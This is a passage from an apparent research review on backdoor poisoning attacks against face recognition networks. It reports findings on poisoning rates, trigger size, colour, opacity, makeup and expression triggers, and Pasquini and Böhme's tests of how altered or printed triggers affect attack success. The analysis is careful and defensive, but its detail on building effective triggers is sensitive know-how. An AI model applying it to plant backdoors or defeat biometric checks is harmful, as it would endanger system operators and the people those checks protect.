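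Clean accuracy hardly changed in most of the networks. For MobileFaceNet, one of the five architectures, it went from 99.6% to 99.5% on the easiest test set after the patch attack. For IRSE50, another of the five, the published clean accuracy after the wave attack is 64.4%, which is hard to reconcile with its near-perfect score on a second measure of how well it separates matching and non-matching pairs.

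The attack was much less reliable in the clean-label version, which leaves the labels correct. The patch reached at most 7.3%, except in one network that had failed to train properly. Results for the wave ranged from 6% to 83.8%, depending on the architecture and the test set.

The tests on isolated extractors did not measure how often a clean extractor matches two faces that carry the same trigger, which is an important control. Le Roux and colleagues' tests of complete systems provide an approximate one. A MobileFaceNet without a backdoor matched 2.9% of pairs with a small patch and 89.6% of pairs with the wave. For other clean architectures, the rate with the wave ranged from 21% to 95.5%. The comparison is inexact because the faces were photographs of prints and screens rather than of live people, and the patch was somewhat smaller than the one used to backdoor extractors. Still, it suggests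 that the 100% rate with the patch comes almost entirely from the backdoor, whereas the wave causes even clean networks to match many faces.

Le Roux and colleagues tested an adversarial example designed to exploit that weakness, a printed mask from *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024). The clean MobileFaceNet matched 97.1% of pairs with the mask. An attacker willing to wear something that conspicuous may not need a backdoor, but a backdoor lets the attacker use a much smaller pattern.

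### How few poisoned images are enough

Le Roux and colleagues also tested the all-to-one attack on MobileFaceNet, with the patch trigger and changed labels, at lower and lower poisoning rates until it failed. The network trained on batches of 1,024 images, adjusting its weights after each batch. The two middle columns of the table are calculations that assume each batch is drawn at random.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images per batch, on average | Batches with at least one | Attack success rate over seven test sets |
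|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51 | almost all | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10 | almost all | 100% |
| 0.005 | 5.1 | 99% | 99.9–100% |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 64% | 96.1–99.3% |
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 40% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.4–4.2% |

The attack still worked almost every time at a rate of one image in 2,000 (0.0005), but it failed completely at one in 10,000. The few matches that remained were probably ordinary errors, since they were rarest on the test sets where the clean network was most accurate.

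Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the collapse happens because the network forgets the trigger when many batches in a row contain no poisoned image. They place the turning point where the average drops below one poisoned image per batch. Their results don't fit that, because at a rate of 0.0005 the average is already half an image and 60% of batches contain none.

Forgetting could still matter if it depends on the length of the gap between poisoned images, but a gap of ten batches can't by itself prevent the network from learning the trigger. A poisoned image appears in about two batches out of five at the higher rate and in one out of ten at the lower. The average person in MS1MV2 has only 68 photographs and appears in roughly one batch out of 84, yet the network learns those people. The comparison is slightly uneven, though, because the clean network had already made 120 passes through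 everyone's ordinary photographs and what it learns from one face helps with others, while only the poisoned images teach it about the patch.

A simpler possibility is that the network was trained on too few poisoned images in total. In a dataset of this size, a rate of 0.0005 means about 2,900 poisoned images, and 0.0001 means about 580. The gaps and the totals changed together, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations, but training with the same poisoned images and a different batch size would help. The success rate was also slightly lower at 0.001 than at 0.0005, which suggests that results vary by a few percentage points for reasons unrelated to the poisoning rate.

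The limit for this network and trigger is therefore between 580 and 2,900 poisoned images. Even 2,900 images are a tiny part of the dataset, but all of them are labeled with one person's name, so that person would have more than 40 times as many photographs as the average person in it.

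## Which patterns work as triggers

An attacker who can poison training images still has to choose a trigger pattern, which can be large or small, solid or faint, in a corner or across the whole face. In the experiments in this section, the researchers generally tested each network with the trigger they had trained it on. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) addressed the separate problem of changing the trigger after training, and found that the attack's success is sensitive to both the trigger's location and its appearance.

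Several of these choices affect how much the trigger changes the picture. By the blending formula given earlier, a trigger that covers n pixels changes the image by

‖x′ − x‖ = α · c · √n

Here α is the opacity and c is the root-mean-square difference between the trigger's pixels and the ones they cover. A solid square 15 pixels wide, like the one Le Roux and colleagues used, changes the image by 15c. A pattern spread over a whole 112-pixel face at an opacity of 0.1 changes it by about 11c. A faint, diffuse trigger can change the image nearly as much as a small solid patch, although no single pixel changes much. This total is only a rough guide to how easily a network learns a trigger, because it ignores position and shape.

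### Size

Abad and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Trigger Characteristics in Image Classification*, varied trigger size, position, colour and poisoning rate together. They tested on handwritten digits (MNIST), the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and TinyImageNet, which has photographs in 200 categories. None of the tests involved face recognition. They retrained parts of four well-known networks on poisoned data, repeated every setting five times, and counted 11,120 backdoored networks in all.

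Abad and colleagues used solid squares 4%, 6% or 8% as wide as the image as triggers, which would be about 4, 7 and 9 pixels on a face image 112 pixels wide. Increasing the width from 6% to 8% often decided whether the attack worked. With 1% of the images poisoned, a black square in the corner succeeded against the ResNet network about 40% of the time at 6% and more than 90% of the time at 8%. On digits, the same increase in width raised the success rate against the AlexNet network from about 10% to as high as 80%. A 10% success rate is effectively a failure, since roughly one test digit in ten belongs to the target class anyway. They conclude that trigger size matters more than the poisoning rate.

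Koffas (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks in Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested much larger triggers, again without faces. The images were CIFAR-10 photographs 32 pixels wide, and the squares covered between 6% and 28% of the picture. With only 10 poisoned images among 50,000, a square in the middle had these success rates after 30 passes through the data:

| Width of the square | Attack success rate |
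|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 26.5% |
| 11 pixels | 60.3% |
| 14 pixels | 81.0% |
| 17 pixels | 89.9% |

With 50 or more poisoned images, every trigger size worked well, so a large trigger is most useful to an attacker who can add very few images. The same trend appeared in all three network designs that Koffas tried.

Clean accuracy hardly depends on the trigger. Koffas saw no effect, and Abad and colleagues mostly measured losses of less than one percentage point. Their largest loss was from 83.96% to 81.90%, for ResNet on TinyImageNet with 2% of the images poisoned. The main drawback of a larger trigger is that it is easier to see, since a square that covers 28% of a face would hide much of it.

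There is less evidence from faces. Chen and colleagues' purple sunglasses worked better than thin black frames, which fits the pattern, but the two pairs also differed in colour and shape.

### Position and shape

The best position for a trigger depends on its size and on the network. In the first of Koffas's networks, the smallest square did worst in the middle (61%, against 64% in the corners), while the largest did best there (95%, against 87%). These figures are averages over different training lengths and numbers of poisoned images. In ResNet18, another design, the middle was always slightly better.

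Abad and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the same dataset. Small squares worked equally well in any corner but worse in the middle, while position made no noticeable difference for the largest squares. On TinyImageNet, only squares in the middle worked reliably. They suggest this is because the subjects of TinyImageNet photographs are often off-centre. That could explain why a trigger in the middle does no worse there, but not why triggers in the corners are unreliable.

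These results are hard to apply to faces because CIFAR-10 photographs have no fixed layout. After the software has straightened and cropped a face, the eyes and mouth are always in about the same place, so a patch in the corner covers hair or background, while one in the middle hides features the network uses.

Shape also matters. Koffas compared squares with horizontal lines of the same area, chosen because lines look more like sunglasses. At 64 pixels, the lines averaged 70–76% and the squares 61–64%. This is probably because these networks scan the image with 3-by-3-pixel filters. By Koffas's count, such a filter touches an 8-by-8 square in 100 positions and a 2-by-32 line in 136, so the line influences more of the first layer's output. (The count for the line is slightly too high, because the line runs the full width of the image and the filter can't slide past both ends.) At 289 pixels,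 the counts are 361 for the square and 373 for the line, and the line's advantage shrinks accordingly. For triggers of 196 pixels or more, scattering the pixels over the image gave even better results.

### Colour

A trigger must differ from the part of the image it covers. Abad and colleagues found that black squares in the corners of the digit images mostly failed because the background there is already black, while white squares in the same corners worked. For a black square on a black background, c is zero in the formula above, so the poisoned image is identical to the original.

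Photographs gave less regular results. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the images poisoned, the smallest black square succeeded about 10% of the time against GoogLeNet, while a white square of the same size succeeded almost 90% of the time. On TinyImageNet, a randomly chosen shade of green did better than black or white. An attacker can't easily predict the best colour without knowing the dataset and the network.

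*Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) tested trigger colour on photographs of faces, although its networks classified hair colour rather than identity. The networks were trained by federated learning, in which several participants train a shared network on their own data and share only the resulting changes to its weights. Two of the ten participants were malicious. An image-editing program added black or white masks and sunglasses to the faces, so that each object varied only in colour.

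When the attackers' target answer was "blond", white masks worked better than black ones by 7.0 percentage points, and white sunglasses worked better than black ones by 6.2. When the target was "black", the black versions worked better by 8.6 and 3.6 points. Clean accuracy stayed between 86.5% and 88.9%. A network that judges hair colour presumably treats pale areas near the head as some evidence of blond hair, so a white trigger pushes it toward that answer. Identity has no simple link to colour, so the effect may well be smaller in face recognition.

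### Opacity

The best test of opacity used face recognition. The results below come from Chen and colleagues' experiments with blended random noise, where the noise was equally strong in training and testing.

| Poisoned images | Success at opacity 0.1 | Success at opacity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 3.38% | 53.74% |
| 230 | 8.69% | 74.70% |
| 577 | 27.96% | 75.02% |
| 1,154 | 44.90% | 93.15% |

Doubling the trigger's opacity helped the attack more than using ten times as many poisoned images. Clean accuracy was also slightly lower with the fainter trigger, at 96.91% with 1,154 poisoned images, compared with 97.72% for the stronger one.

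Some patterns are more visible than others at the same opacity. Chen and colleagues report that at an opacity of 0.2, the Hello Kitty cartoon shows up clearly, like a watermark, while the noise is still hard to notice. However, the cartoon works as a trigger at much lower opacities than the noise does.

### Patches and diffuse triggers on faces

*MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) compared its trigger with six earlier ones on two sets of celebrity photographs. One set had 62 people from PubFig with 72 photographs each, and the other had 270 people from VGGFace2 with 500 each. The networks were all identity classifiers. The table gives averages over three network designs at a stated poisoning rate of 10%.

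| Trigger | Success, PubFig | Success, VGGFace2 | Clean accuracy, PubFig | Clean accuracy, VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | – | – | 89.02% | 98.71% |
| Fixed patch | 100% | 99.56% | 87.02% | 98.34% |
| Picture blended over the image | 100% | 100% | 87.48% | 98.43% |
| Slight warping of the image | 23.58% | 99.88% | 80.72% | 98.34% |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 58.06% | 100% | 69.20% | 76.89% |
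| Faint wave, correct labels | 11.06% | 49.04% | 85.76% | 98.30% |
| Imitation reflection, correct labels | 24.99% | 68.08% | 85.40% | 98.27% |
| Makeup | 96.03% | 99.83% | 89.39% | 98.35% |

The patch and the blended picture worked on both datasets, so a trigger can cover the whole image and still work. Subtle triggers were less reliable. Warping almost always worked on the larger dataset but mostly failed on the smaller one, which Sun and colleagues attribute to a shortage of training images. Photographs of one person already vary in pose, lighting and sharpness, and a network can fail to learn a trigger that is weaker than those differences.

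The two clean-label results are hard to interpret. A clean-label attack can alter only the target's own photographs, which made up 1.6% of the PubFig set and 0.4% of the VGGFace2 set, so a 10% poisoning rate would have been impossible. For the other attacks, 10% is very high, because it gives the target about 6 times as many poisoned photographs as genuine ones in PubFig and 27 times as many in VGGFace2.

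### Expressions and photo filters

Some triggers are changes to the face itself. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) argued that a smile, unlike a hat or glasses, can't be removed at a border checkpoint. They tested four filters from the photo-editing app FaceApp and four natural facial movements.

For the filters, the researchers trained a network on ten celebrities from VGGFace2 and made one person pass as another. For the natural movements, they used photographs from CelebA, which records both identity and expression. They trained the network on people without the chosen expression, then added photographs of everyone making it, all labelled as the target, so that the network would identify anyone making that expression as the target.

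| Trigger | Success, fewer poisoned images | Success, more poisoned images | Clean accuracy, more poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 70.0% | 85.0% | 90.4% |
| Young-age filter | 66.7% | 94.7% | 93.4% |
| Makeup filter | 58.3% | 68.4% | 93.4% |
| Smile filter | 81.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Natural smile | 70% | 90% | 94% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% | 70% | 86% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% | 94% |
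| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% | 96% |

The stated poisoning rates were 10% and 15% for the filters and 33% and 50% for the expressions. The expression rates are probably shares of the pictures under the target's name, because 10 or 20 poisoned photographs alongside about 20 genuine ones would give those percentages. The poisoned photographs would make up about 5% and 9% of the whole training set.

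These success rates are very imprecise. Each expression had only ten test photographs, so the apparent drop for narrowed eyes comes from one photograph. The filter results also seem to come from small samples (94.7% is 18 out of 19). These results show that a network can learn such triggers, but not which one works best.

The filters are hard to notice because they make small, plausible changes across most of the image. The old-age filter altered 88% of the image, and the other three altered between 77% and 80%. To estimate how different the pictures look, Sarkar and colleagues used perceptual hashing, which reduces an image to a 64-bit fingerprint. The old-age filter changed 4 bits and the makeup filter changed 2, while pasted purple sunglasses changed 10.

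This method is a weak substitute for showing the pictures to people, because it first shrinks the image and removes its colour, which discards much of the lipstick and many of the wrinkles that a person would see. A better argument for the filters is that altered selfies are normal on social media. That argument applies much less at a border, where the camera takes the picture and a traveller can't apply a filter.

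### Makeup as a trigger

*From Detection to Correction* (2025), a paper on defences, describes a general shift from patches to makeup, hats and glasses as triggers. It illustrates the makeup attack with pictures of James Bond. The network recognises him with a bare face but identifies him as Donald Trump when he wears the trigger makeup.

*MakeupAttack* uses a program called a generator to copy the makeup style from a reference photograph onto a photograph of another person's face. One part of its training matches the colours of the lips, skin and eye shadow to the reference, and another limits how much the rest of the face changes. Sun and colleagues trained it on 2,719 photographs with makeup and 1,115 without.

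The attackers then alternate between training the face recognition network and adjusting the generator. After training the network on the poisoned photographs for a while, they adjust the generator so that the network's embeddings of made-up faces come closer to those of the target's genuine photographs. They measure the remaining gap as 1 − cos(e₁, e₂), where e₁ is the embedding of a genuine photograph of the target and e₂ is the embedding of a made-up face with random noise added. Finally, they replace the poisoned photographs with new ones and continue training.

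Sun and colleagues assume an attacker who can only query the network and poison part of its data, but their attack replaces images during training, which requires more access than adding one batch beforehand. The replacement made little difference to the attack's success rate, which still averaged 95.41% on PubFig and 99.67% on VGGFace2 with a fixed set of poisoned photographs. However, clean accuracy on PubFig was lower with the fixed set, at 85.09% instead of 89.39%.

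The trigger is hard to notice because it looks like makeup, and a reviewer has no reason to remove a photograph of someone wearing makeup. It also varies between pictures because the attackers choose whichever of several reference photographs best suits each face, so the poisoned images don't all share one obvious pattern. In the test they always use the most common reference, which makes the trigger easier for the network to recognise. The generator applied the makeup in the test too, so these success rates don't show whether real cosmetics would work.

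### Eyebrows, lips, glasses and beards

In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked self-supervised encoders, which learn to represent faces from unlabeled photographs. Other developers then build classifiers on top of these encoders. The attacker retrains the encoder and controls the whole process, so the results aren't comparable with those from attacks that only poison the training data.

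The four triggers follow 68 landmark points on each face, which means that they change size and shape with the person. One fills in the eyebrows with dark grey, one reddens the lips, one adds glasses, and one adds a beard whose colour suits the face. In a test where the final classifier had to name a person's race, the success rates were:

- eyebrows: 99.82%
- lips: 98.71%
- glasses: 96.07%
- beard: 81.86%

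Accuracy on ordinary faces stayed within about one percentage point of the clean encoder's 76.29%. The eyebrow trigger also succeeded more than 99% of the time on emotion and age classification, but none of these tasks is face recognition.

In a search test, Chen, Yin and colleagues searched a gallery of faces with altered photographs and counted how often the results included somebody from the target group. The first result was from that group 55.83% of the time with the backdoored encoder, compared with 11.67% for a clean encoder given the same photographs. The first five results included somebody from the group 93.50% of the time with the backdoored encoder and 48.67% with the clean one, so about half of the top-five success rate didn't require a backdoor.

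The beard did worst despite covering the largest area, but this may not contradict the rule that bigger triggers work better. Its colour and outline vary with the face, unlike Koffas's squares, which looked the same in every picture. Chen, Yin and colleagues also think this variation makes the beard harder to learn.

### What the attacker has to trade

A conspicuous trigger is easier to plant than a faint one, which needs more poisoned photographs and so gives reviewers more chances to notice something. Makeup partly avoids this tradeoff because a visible change doesn't attract suspicion if people expect to see it.

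A fixed pattern is easier for a network to learn than a varying one, but it gives defenders one recurring feature to look for. MakeupAttack therefore varies the makeup during training.

Another disadvantage of natural triggers is that people may set them off by accident. The smile backdoor in *FaceHack* is an extreme case. The network identified nine of the ten smiling test faces as the target. Its 94% accuracy on clean photographs doesn't contradict this, because the people in those photographs weren't smiling. In everyday use, the network would keep giving different people the same name, and the operator would probably notice within hours.

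A network can sometimes learn a more specific object as its trigger. When Chen and colleagues tried other glasses on their backdoored networks, none produced the target identity. Makeup, eyebrows and beards are harder to keep distinct because they have no exact make or model. Chen, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may naturally have features that resemble one of their triggers, and that they have not measured how often this would activate the backdoor. The risk would also differ between groups, because beards, glasses and makeup are more common in some than in others.

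In a system that compares faces, an all-to-one backdoor is less likely to be set off by chance, because both people must carry the trigger. If 1% of people happened to have it, one random pair in 10,000 would falsely match. That is still 100 times the limit for an operator who allows one false match in a million, so a large enough test on ordinary photographs could reveal the backdoor.

An attacker can reduce the risk of accidental activation by requiring two triggers at once, as in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, where one trigger alone rarely worked. If 1% of people wore each object, independently of the other, one person in 10,000 would wear both. However, the attacker then has to wear both objects past the camera and the guards.

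## The experiment that measured trigger sensitivity in face recognition

A camera will rarely record a trigger exactly as it looked in the training images. In *Trembling triggers*, published in June 2020, Pasquini and Böhme took a face recognition network with a backdoor, altered its trigger in 18 different ways and measured how quickly the attack stopped working. Other researchers had tested how geometric changes affect adversarial patches, but Pasquini and Böhme knew of no similar work on backdoors.

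### The network and the photographs

Pasquini and Böhme used a copy of VGG-Face that Liu and colleagues had backdoored with their neuron-based method and released in 2018. The target in Liu and colleagues' demonstration is the actor A.J. Buckley.

The release included two backdoored face networks, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark spread over the whole picture. Pasquini and Böhme chose the square because its attack success rate was higher. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the square succeeded on 86.8% of photographs of known people and the watermark on 59.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to layers of the network that pass on only the strongest signal from each region, which makes a watermark's signal more likely to get lost.

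The square is in the lower right of the picture and covers about 7% of its area. In an image 224 pixels wide, the square is about 59 pixels across.

Pasquini and Böhme tested the network on two sets of photographs. The first has a picture of each of the 2,622 people the network was trained to recognize. The second has 1,000 pictures of other people, which Liu and colleagues had taken from the public collection Labeled Faces in the Wild. Pasquini and Böhme measured attack success on both sets, but accuracy only on the first. They also recorded the network's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to the name it predicted.

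With the trigger unaltered, the network classified 89% of the known people as the target and identified 10% correctly. For strangers, the attack success rate was close to 100%. Without a trigger, the network identified known people correctly about 75% of the time, 3 percentage points less than before the poisoning.

### Altering the trigger and leaving the face alone

Every test altered the trigger first and then inserted it into an unaltered photograph. As before, T is the picture of the trigger and M is the mask that marks where it goes. A change of strength θ turns them into Tθ and Mθ, and the poisoned image is:

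x′ = (1 − λMθ) · x + λMθ · Tθ

All the tests used an opacity λ of 0.7, following Liu and colleagues (the equivalent setting in their software is a transparency of 0.3). When θ corresponds to no change, the formula gives the ordinary backdoor test with identical triggers.

Suppose a skin pixel has a red value of 200 and the trigger has a value of 40 there. The blended pixel is 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 40 = 88. Brightening the trigger by half raises its value to 60 and the blended pixel to 102. Removing that part of the trigger makes Mθ zero there, so the pixel returns to 200.

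Removing part of the trigger in this way reveals the face or background behind it, whereas covering the trigger with a hand or sleeve would add something new to the picture. A change in lighting or focus would also be different, because it would affect the face and the trigger together. Pasquini and Böhme compare their work to tests of digital watermarks, in which researchers usually distort the whole marked picture.

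The researchers made seven kinds of geometric change to the trigger, five kinds of removal and six changes to colour or detail. When rotating, resizing or shearing (slanting) the square, they kept its centre in place so that an accidental shift would not affect the result. These changes still add a little extra distortion, because software has to estimate new pixel values when it turns or stretches a picture.

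### What each change did

Attack success fell steadily as most changes grew stronger, but some had little effect and a few made the attack work better.

| Change to the trigger | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|
| Shifting it sideways, vertically or diagonally | Mostly falls, but rises toward the centre of the picture and peaks at multiples of 8 pixels |
| Rotating it | Falls, about equally in both directions |
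| Shearing it | Falls, about equally in both directions |
| Resizing it | Falls, much more for shrinking than for enlarging |
| Removing part of it | Falls, fastest when the upper-left or inner part is missing |
| Making it brighter or darker | Falls, about equally in both directions |
| Raising its contrast | Rises |
| Raising its opacity | Rises |
| Fading it to grey | Falls |
| Smoothing it with a median filter | Falls |
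| Changing its sharpness | Hardly changes |

As attack success fell, accuracy rose toward its normal level. When the trigger was weakened, the network therefore usually gave either the target's name or the person's own, and seldom a random name. Its confidence in the target fell along with the success rate.

The strangers' photographs showed the same pattern, but the attack's success rate fell more slowly. Pasquini and Böhme suggest that this is because no familiar face competes with the trigger, which probably also explains Liu and colleagues' better results on strangers. An outsider trying to pass as an employee would also be a stranger to the network, so the results for known people may understate how inaccurate such an attacker's trigger can be and still work.

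For each kind of change, the researchers looked for the mildest version that brought attack success below 50% and published a picture of it. They found no change too small to see that was enough. They concluded that misplacing the trigger and hiding part of it limited the attack most.

### Why some changes helped

The formula given earlier for how much a trigger changes the picture, α · c · √n, explains several of the odd results. Raising the opacity increases α, and raising the contrast usually increases c, the difference between the trigger and what it covers. Both changes make the trigger stronger than it was in training, and the network responded to it more often. Liu and colleagues' tests on known people apparently used a separate network for each opacity. The success rate in those tests was 36.2% at an opacity of 0.3, 59.2% at 0.5, 86.8% at 0.7 and 98.8% for a solid trigger.

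The same formula probably explains why shrinking the trigger lowered the success rate more than enlarging it did. A square reduced to 80% of its width keeps only 64% of its area and loses fine detail. A square enlarged to 120% has 44% more area and hides more of whatever is behind it. But enlarging still lowered the success rate, and so did rotation, which leaves the area unchanged. The network had therefore learned something about the pattern and its scale.

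Moving the square toward the centre covers more of the face, which probably helps by hiding features that the network would otherwise use to recognise the person. The upper-left part of the square may matter for a similar reason. When the square is in the lower right of the picture, that part is the most likely to cover the face, so removing it both weakens the trigger and uncovers the mouth or cheek. Pasquini and Böhme also suspect that the content under the trigger plays a role.

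That explanation doesn't work for the inner part of the square, which also mattered more than its area would suggest. Some of the pattern there must have been especially useful to the network. Removing the outer part, or the lower-right part, did no more harm than removing the same number of pixels at random. This helps someone holding a printed square by its lower edge, because their fingers would mostly cover the less important parts.

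Sharpness had almost no effect. Pasquini and Böhme speculate that the network's first layers could cancel out sharpening, because sharpening is a weighted sum of neighbouring pixels and those layers perform the same kind of operation. They did not test this explanation.

### JPEG compression and the 8-pixel pattern

Surprisingly, attack success had local peaks when the trigger was shifted by zero or a multiple of 8 pixels, rather than falling smoothly as the trigger moved. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and simplifies each block separately. A trigger keeps the same alignment with these blocks only when it shifts by a multiple of 8 pixels, so Pasquini and Böhme suggested that compression might be responsible for the peaks.

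They had another reason to examine compression. The test procedure they inherited from Liu and colleagues inserted the trigger and then saved each picture as a JPEG at a quality setting of 75. A network could in principle learn to recognise the traces that compression leaves along the edge of the square, and the backdoor would then fail on uncompressed pictures.

To check, they repeated all the tests without the final compression, and the attack worked slightly better. With an unaltered trigger, success was 0.68 percentage points higher, or about 18 of the 2,622 photographs. For each of the 18 kinds of change, average success was also higher, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The largest difference at any single setting was 1.9 points, for a diagonal shift. These differences are tiny but consistent in direction, and they rule out the idea that the backdoor depends on traces from the final compression.

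They also limit how far that compression can explain the 8-pixel peaks. Its effect varied by only about 1 point across the sideways shifts, about 1 point across the vertical ones and 2 points across the diagonal ones, so it can't have produced a peak much taller than that. Compression at an earlier stage could still be involved, because the photographs and the released trigger had already been saved as JPEGs before the experiment. The network is another possible cause, because it repeatedly halves the picture's resolution during processing. After three halvings, each point in its internal picture corresponds to a step of 8 pixels in the original.

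### Faces that the square touches

The square was in the same place in every photograph, but the position of the face varied, so the square covered part of some faces and missed others. Pasquini and Böhme sorted the 2,622 photographs into three groups, using software that finds points on the mouth, jaw and other features, and compared the attack's success in each group.

The attack worked best on the faces the square didn't touch, and this remained true as the researchers altered the trigger. The gap was widest when they had removed the trigger completely, so it can't be explained only by triggers being more effective when they stay clear of the face. The researchers then tested photographs without any trigger.

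| Where the square would be | Accuracy before poisoning | Accuracy after poisoning | Named as the target after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of the face | 54% | 48% | 32% |
| Over the edge of the face but not the mouth | 98% | 95% | 3% |
| Over the edge of the face and the mouth | 97% | 91% | 6% |

The first group was difficult for the network even before the poisoning. A face that lies clear of the square tends to be small, and VGG-Face was apparently bad at recognising small faces. But before the poisoning, the network almost never misidentified anyone in these groups as the target. Afterward, it misidentified nearly a third of the people in the first group as the target, even though their pictures contained no trigger.

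This also resolves an apparent contradiction with the shift tests, where moving the square onto the face helped the attack. In both cases the network had less information about the person, either because the face was small or because the square covered part of it. Pasquini and Böhme did not test faces of equal size with the square on and off the face, so we can't tell from their comparison whether avoiding the face has any benefit of its own.

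### How much of the success came from the trigger

The figures for photographs without a trigger can be used to correct the headline success rate of 89%. Pasquini and Böhme observed that accuracy and attack success added up to almost 100% in all their tests, so nearly every wrong answer was the target. If that were also true of clean photographs, which the network gets wrong about 25% of the time, it would name the target in about 25% of them.

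The table gives a lower figure. In the first group, the network misidentified about 52% of the faces and named 32% as the target, so about 62% of its errors went to the target. In the other two groups, the share was 60% and 67%. If the overall error rate is 25%, these shares mean that the network named about 16% of the photographs without a trigger as the target and gave the other 9% some other wrong name.

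Completely removing the trigger leaves a clean photograph, so the success rate in the removal tests should also end at 16%. The rule that all errors go to the target is nearly exact when the trigger is intact, because the network identifies 89% of photographs as the target and 10% correctly. The rule becomes less accurate as the trigger disappears.

The trigger therefore added about 73 percentage points to the attack's success, rather than 89. Without the trigger, the network would not have identified about 84% of the photographs as the target, and the trigger changed the answer for roughly 87% of those. This is still strong evidence of a working backdoor. If the no-trigger rate had been 25%, the trigger would have added only 64 points.

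The correction matters more for the small faces. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the trigger added at most 68 points in that group. The accuracy figures imply that the group held roughly two-fifths of the photographs. Since the overall success rate was 89%, the attack must have succeeded on at least 80% of the other photographs. At most 6% of those would have been named as the target without the trigger, so it added at least 74 points there. The trigger therefore added least for the small faces, even though the attack looked most successful on them. This is partly because more of the small faces would have been named as the target anyway.

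The bias toward the target probably comes from how Liu and colleagues retrained the network. Every plain substitute picture had a copy with the trigger, so half of the retraining pictures were labelled as the target. A network trained on such data would plausibly output the most common label when it can't recognise a face. Chen and colleagues added only a few dozen poisoned pictures to a set of 600,000, which would bias the network toward the target much less.

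### Eight volunteers with printed squares

Pasquini and Böhme then tested whether their results with pasted-in triggers would hold for a real object. They printed the square at several resolutions, mounted the prints on a rigid backing and attached a holder behind each so that a volunteer could hold it up without covering the square.

Each of the eight volunteers sat in front of a webcam and could see the live picture on the screen. The software first took a photograph without the trigger, then inserted the digital square into it in a series of positions, sizes and angles. For each placement, the screen showed a red frame, and the software took a picture when the volunteer had moved the printed square to match the frame. This gave pairs of photographs of the same person, one with a digital trigger and one with a printed trigger in nearly the same place.

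The volunteers did the tests in different rooms and under different lighting. The researchers used printed squares to repeat the tests of rotation, resizing and the three kinds of shift, but not the tests of partly hidden or recoloured triggers.

The printed and digital squares had similar success rates, both overall and for particular changes. The network was generally less confident with the printed squares, by an amount that varied from person to person. For one volunteer, confidence was lower even with the printed square in its normal position, while for another it was lower only after the square had moved far enough.

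Because of their lower confidence, some of the printed triggers that counted as successes might fail in a system like the one Chen and colleagues assumed, which rejects answers below a probability of 0.85. Lower confidence makes no difference to a classifier that always picks the most likely name.

The trial is good evidence that the backdoor can work outside a computer, because the network had never been trained on photographs of a printed square, and even its retraining pictures were artificial. It is weaker evidence about how well an attacker would do, because the red frame showed the volunteers where to hold the square, and an attacker at a door would have to guess the position. Eight people are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and repeated pictures of the same person in the same room are not independent tests.

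The printed and digital triggers also differed in opacity. The digital square let 30% of the background show through, whereas a square printed on a rigid card hides everything behind it. More opaque triggers had worked better in the digital tests, so the printed square's opacity may have made up for some of the detail lost in printing and photographing. A printed square and a digital one may therefore have had the same success rate for different reasons.

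The network had not been trained to recognise any of the volunteers, so its no-trigger rate for known people doesn't apply to them. Their rate could well be higher, because the network tended to output the target when it failed to recognise a face. The first photograph in each session could have provided a no-trigger rate for the volunteers, but the published comparison is between the printed and digital squares.

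### The same tests on an age classifier

To see whether the findings applied to another task, Pasquini and Böhme repeated the digital tests on the age classifier mentioned earlier, whose target answer was "0 to 2 years". Liu and colleagues had also poisoned this network by the same method and released it, but its design and trigger square were different. The test set had 1,000 photographs.

As with the face network, stronger changes mostly reduced the success rate, changes in opposite directions had similar effects, and the wrong answers were mostly the target. But moving the square toward the centre no longer raised the success rate, and which part of the square was missing no longer mattered much. Those two findings for the face network therefore seem to depend on the particular trigger, its position or the task.

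The success rate also fell more slowly than in face recognition, but that doesn't necessarily mean this backdoor was more robust. The rate started a little below 85% and never fell below 40%, even with the trigger completely gone, so its curve was bound to look flatter than one that could fall from 89% to 16%. Photographs of real infants would count toward the 40% unless the researchers excluded them.

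For the same reason, a success rate of 50% means something different for each network:

| Network | Success with the intact trigger | No-trigger rate | Added by the trigger | Share of the added success left at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition, known people | 89% | about 16% | about 73 points | about 47% |
| Age classification | just under 85% | at least 40% | about 45 points | about 20% |

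A change to the trigger that lowers the attack's success rate to 50% removes roughly half of the trigger's effect in face recognition, but about four-fifths in age classification. Comparing the two networks by the change needed to reach 50% would therefore make the age backdoor look more robust than it is.

In the age tests, Pasquini and Böhme's starting success rate on the released copy of the network was about 15 points below the 100% that Liu and colleagues reported. For the face network, the two teams' results were within about 2 points of each other. The larger difference is puzzling, and Pasquini and Böhme don't discuss it. It is a reason to put less weight on the age results.

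### Is the attack fragile or robust?

Pasquini and Böhme conclude that misplacing the trigger or hiding part of it limits the attack. They also call the attack "somewhat robust" because no invisible change brought its success below 50%. These conclusions are compatible because the changes that limit the attack can be easy to see and still be very common.

Invisibility is a sensible standard for someone who secretly modifies digital pictures. For example, a defender might hope to disable any hidden trigger by altering every picture slightly before the network sees it, without spoiling the pictures for other uses. The results suggest that light processing of this kind would not have stopped this backdoor, and the JPEG test supports that. (The defender would be processing the whole picture, however, and most of the experiments altered only the trigger.)

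The finding about misplacement is the more important one for physical attacks, where it hardly matters whether an error is visible. If the printed square is 10 centimetres wide, a shift of 8 pixels in the picture corresponds to about 1.4 centimetres. People comparing two photographs would have no trouble seeing that shift, but someone holding up a card could easily be off by that much or more. Errors in distance and angle are just as hard to avoid.

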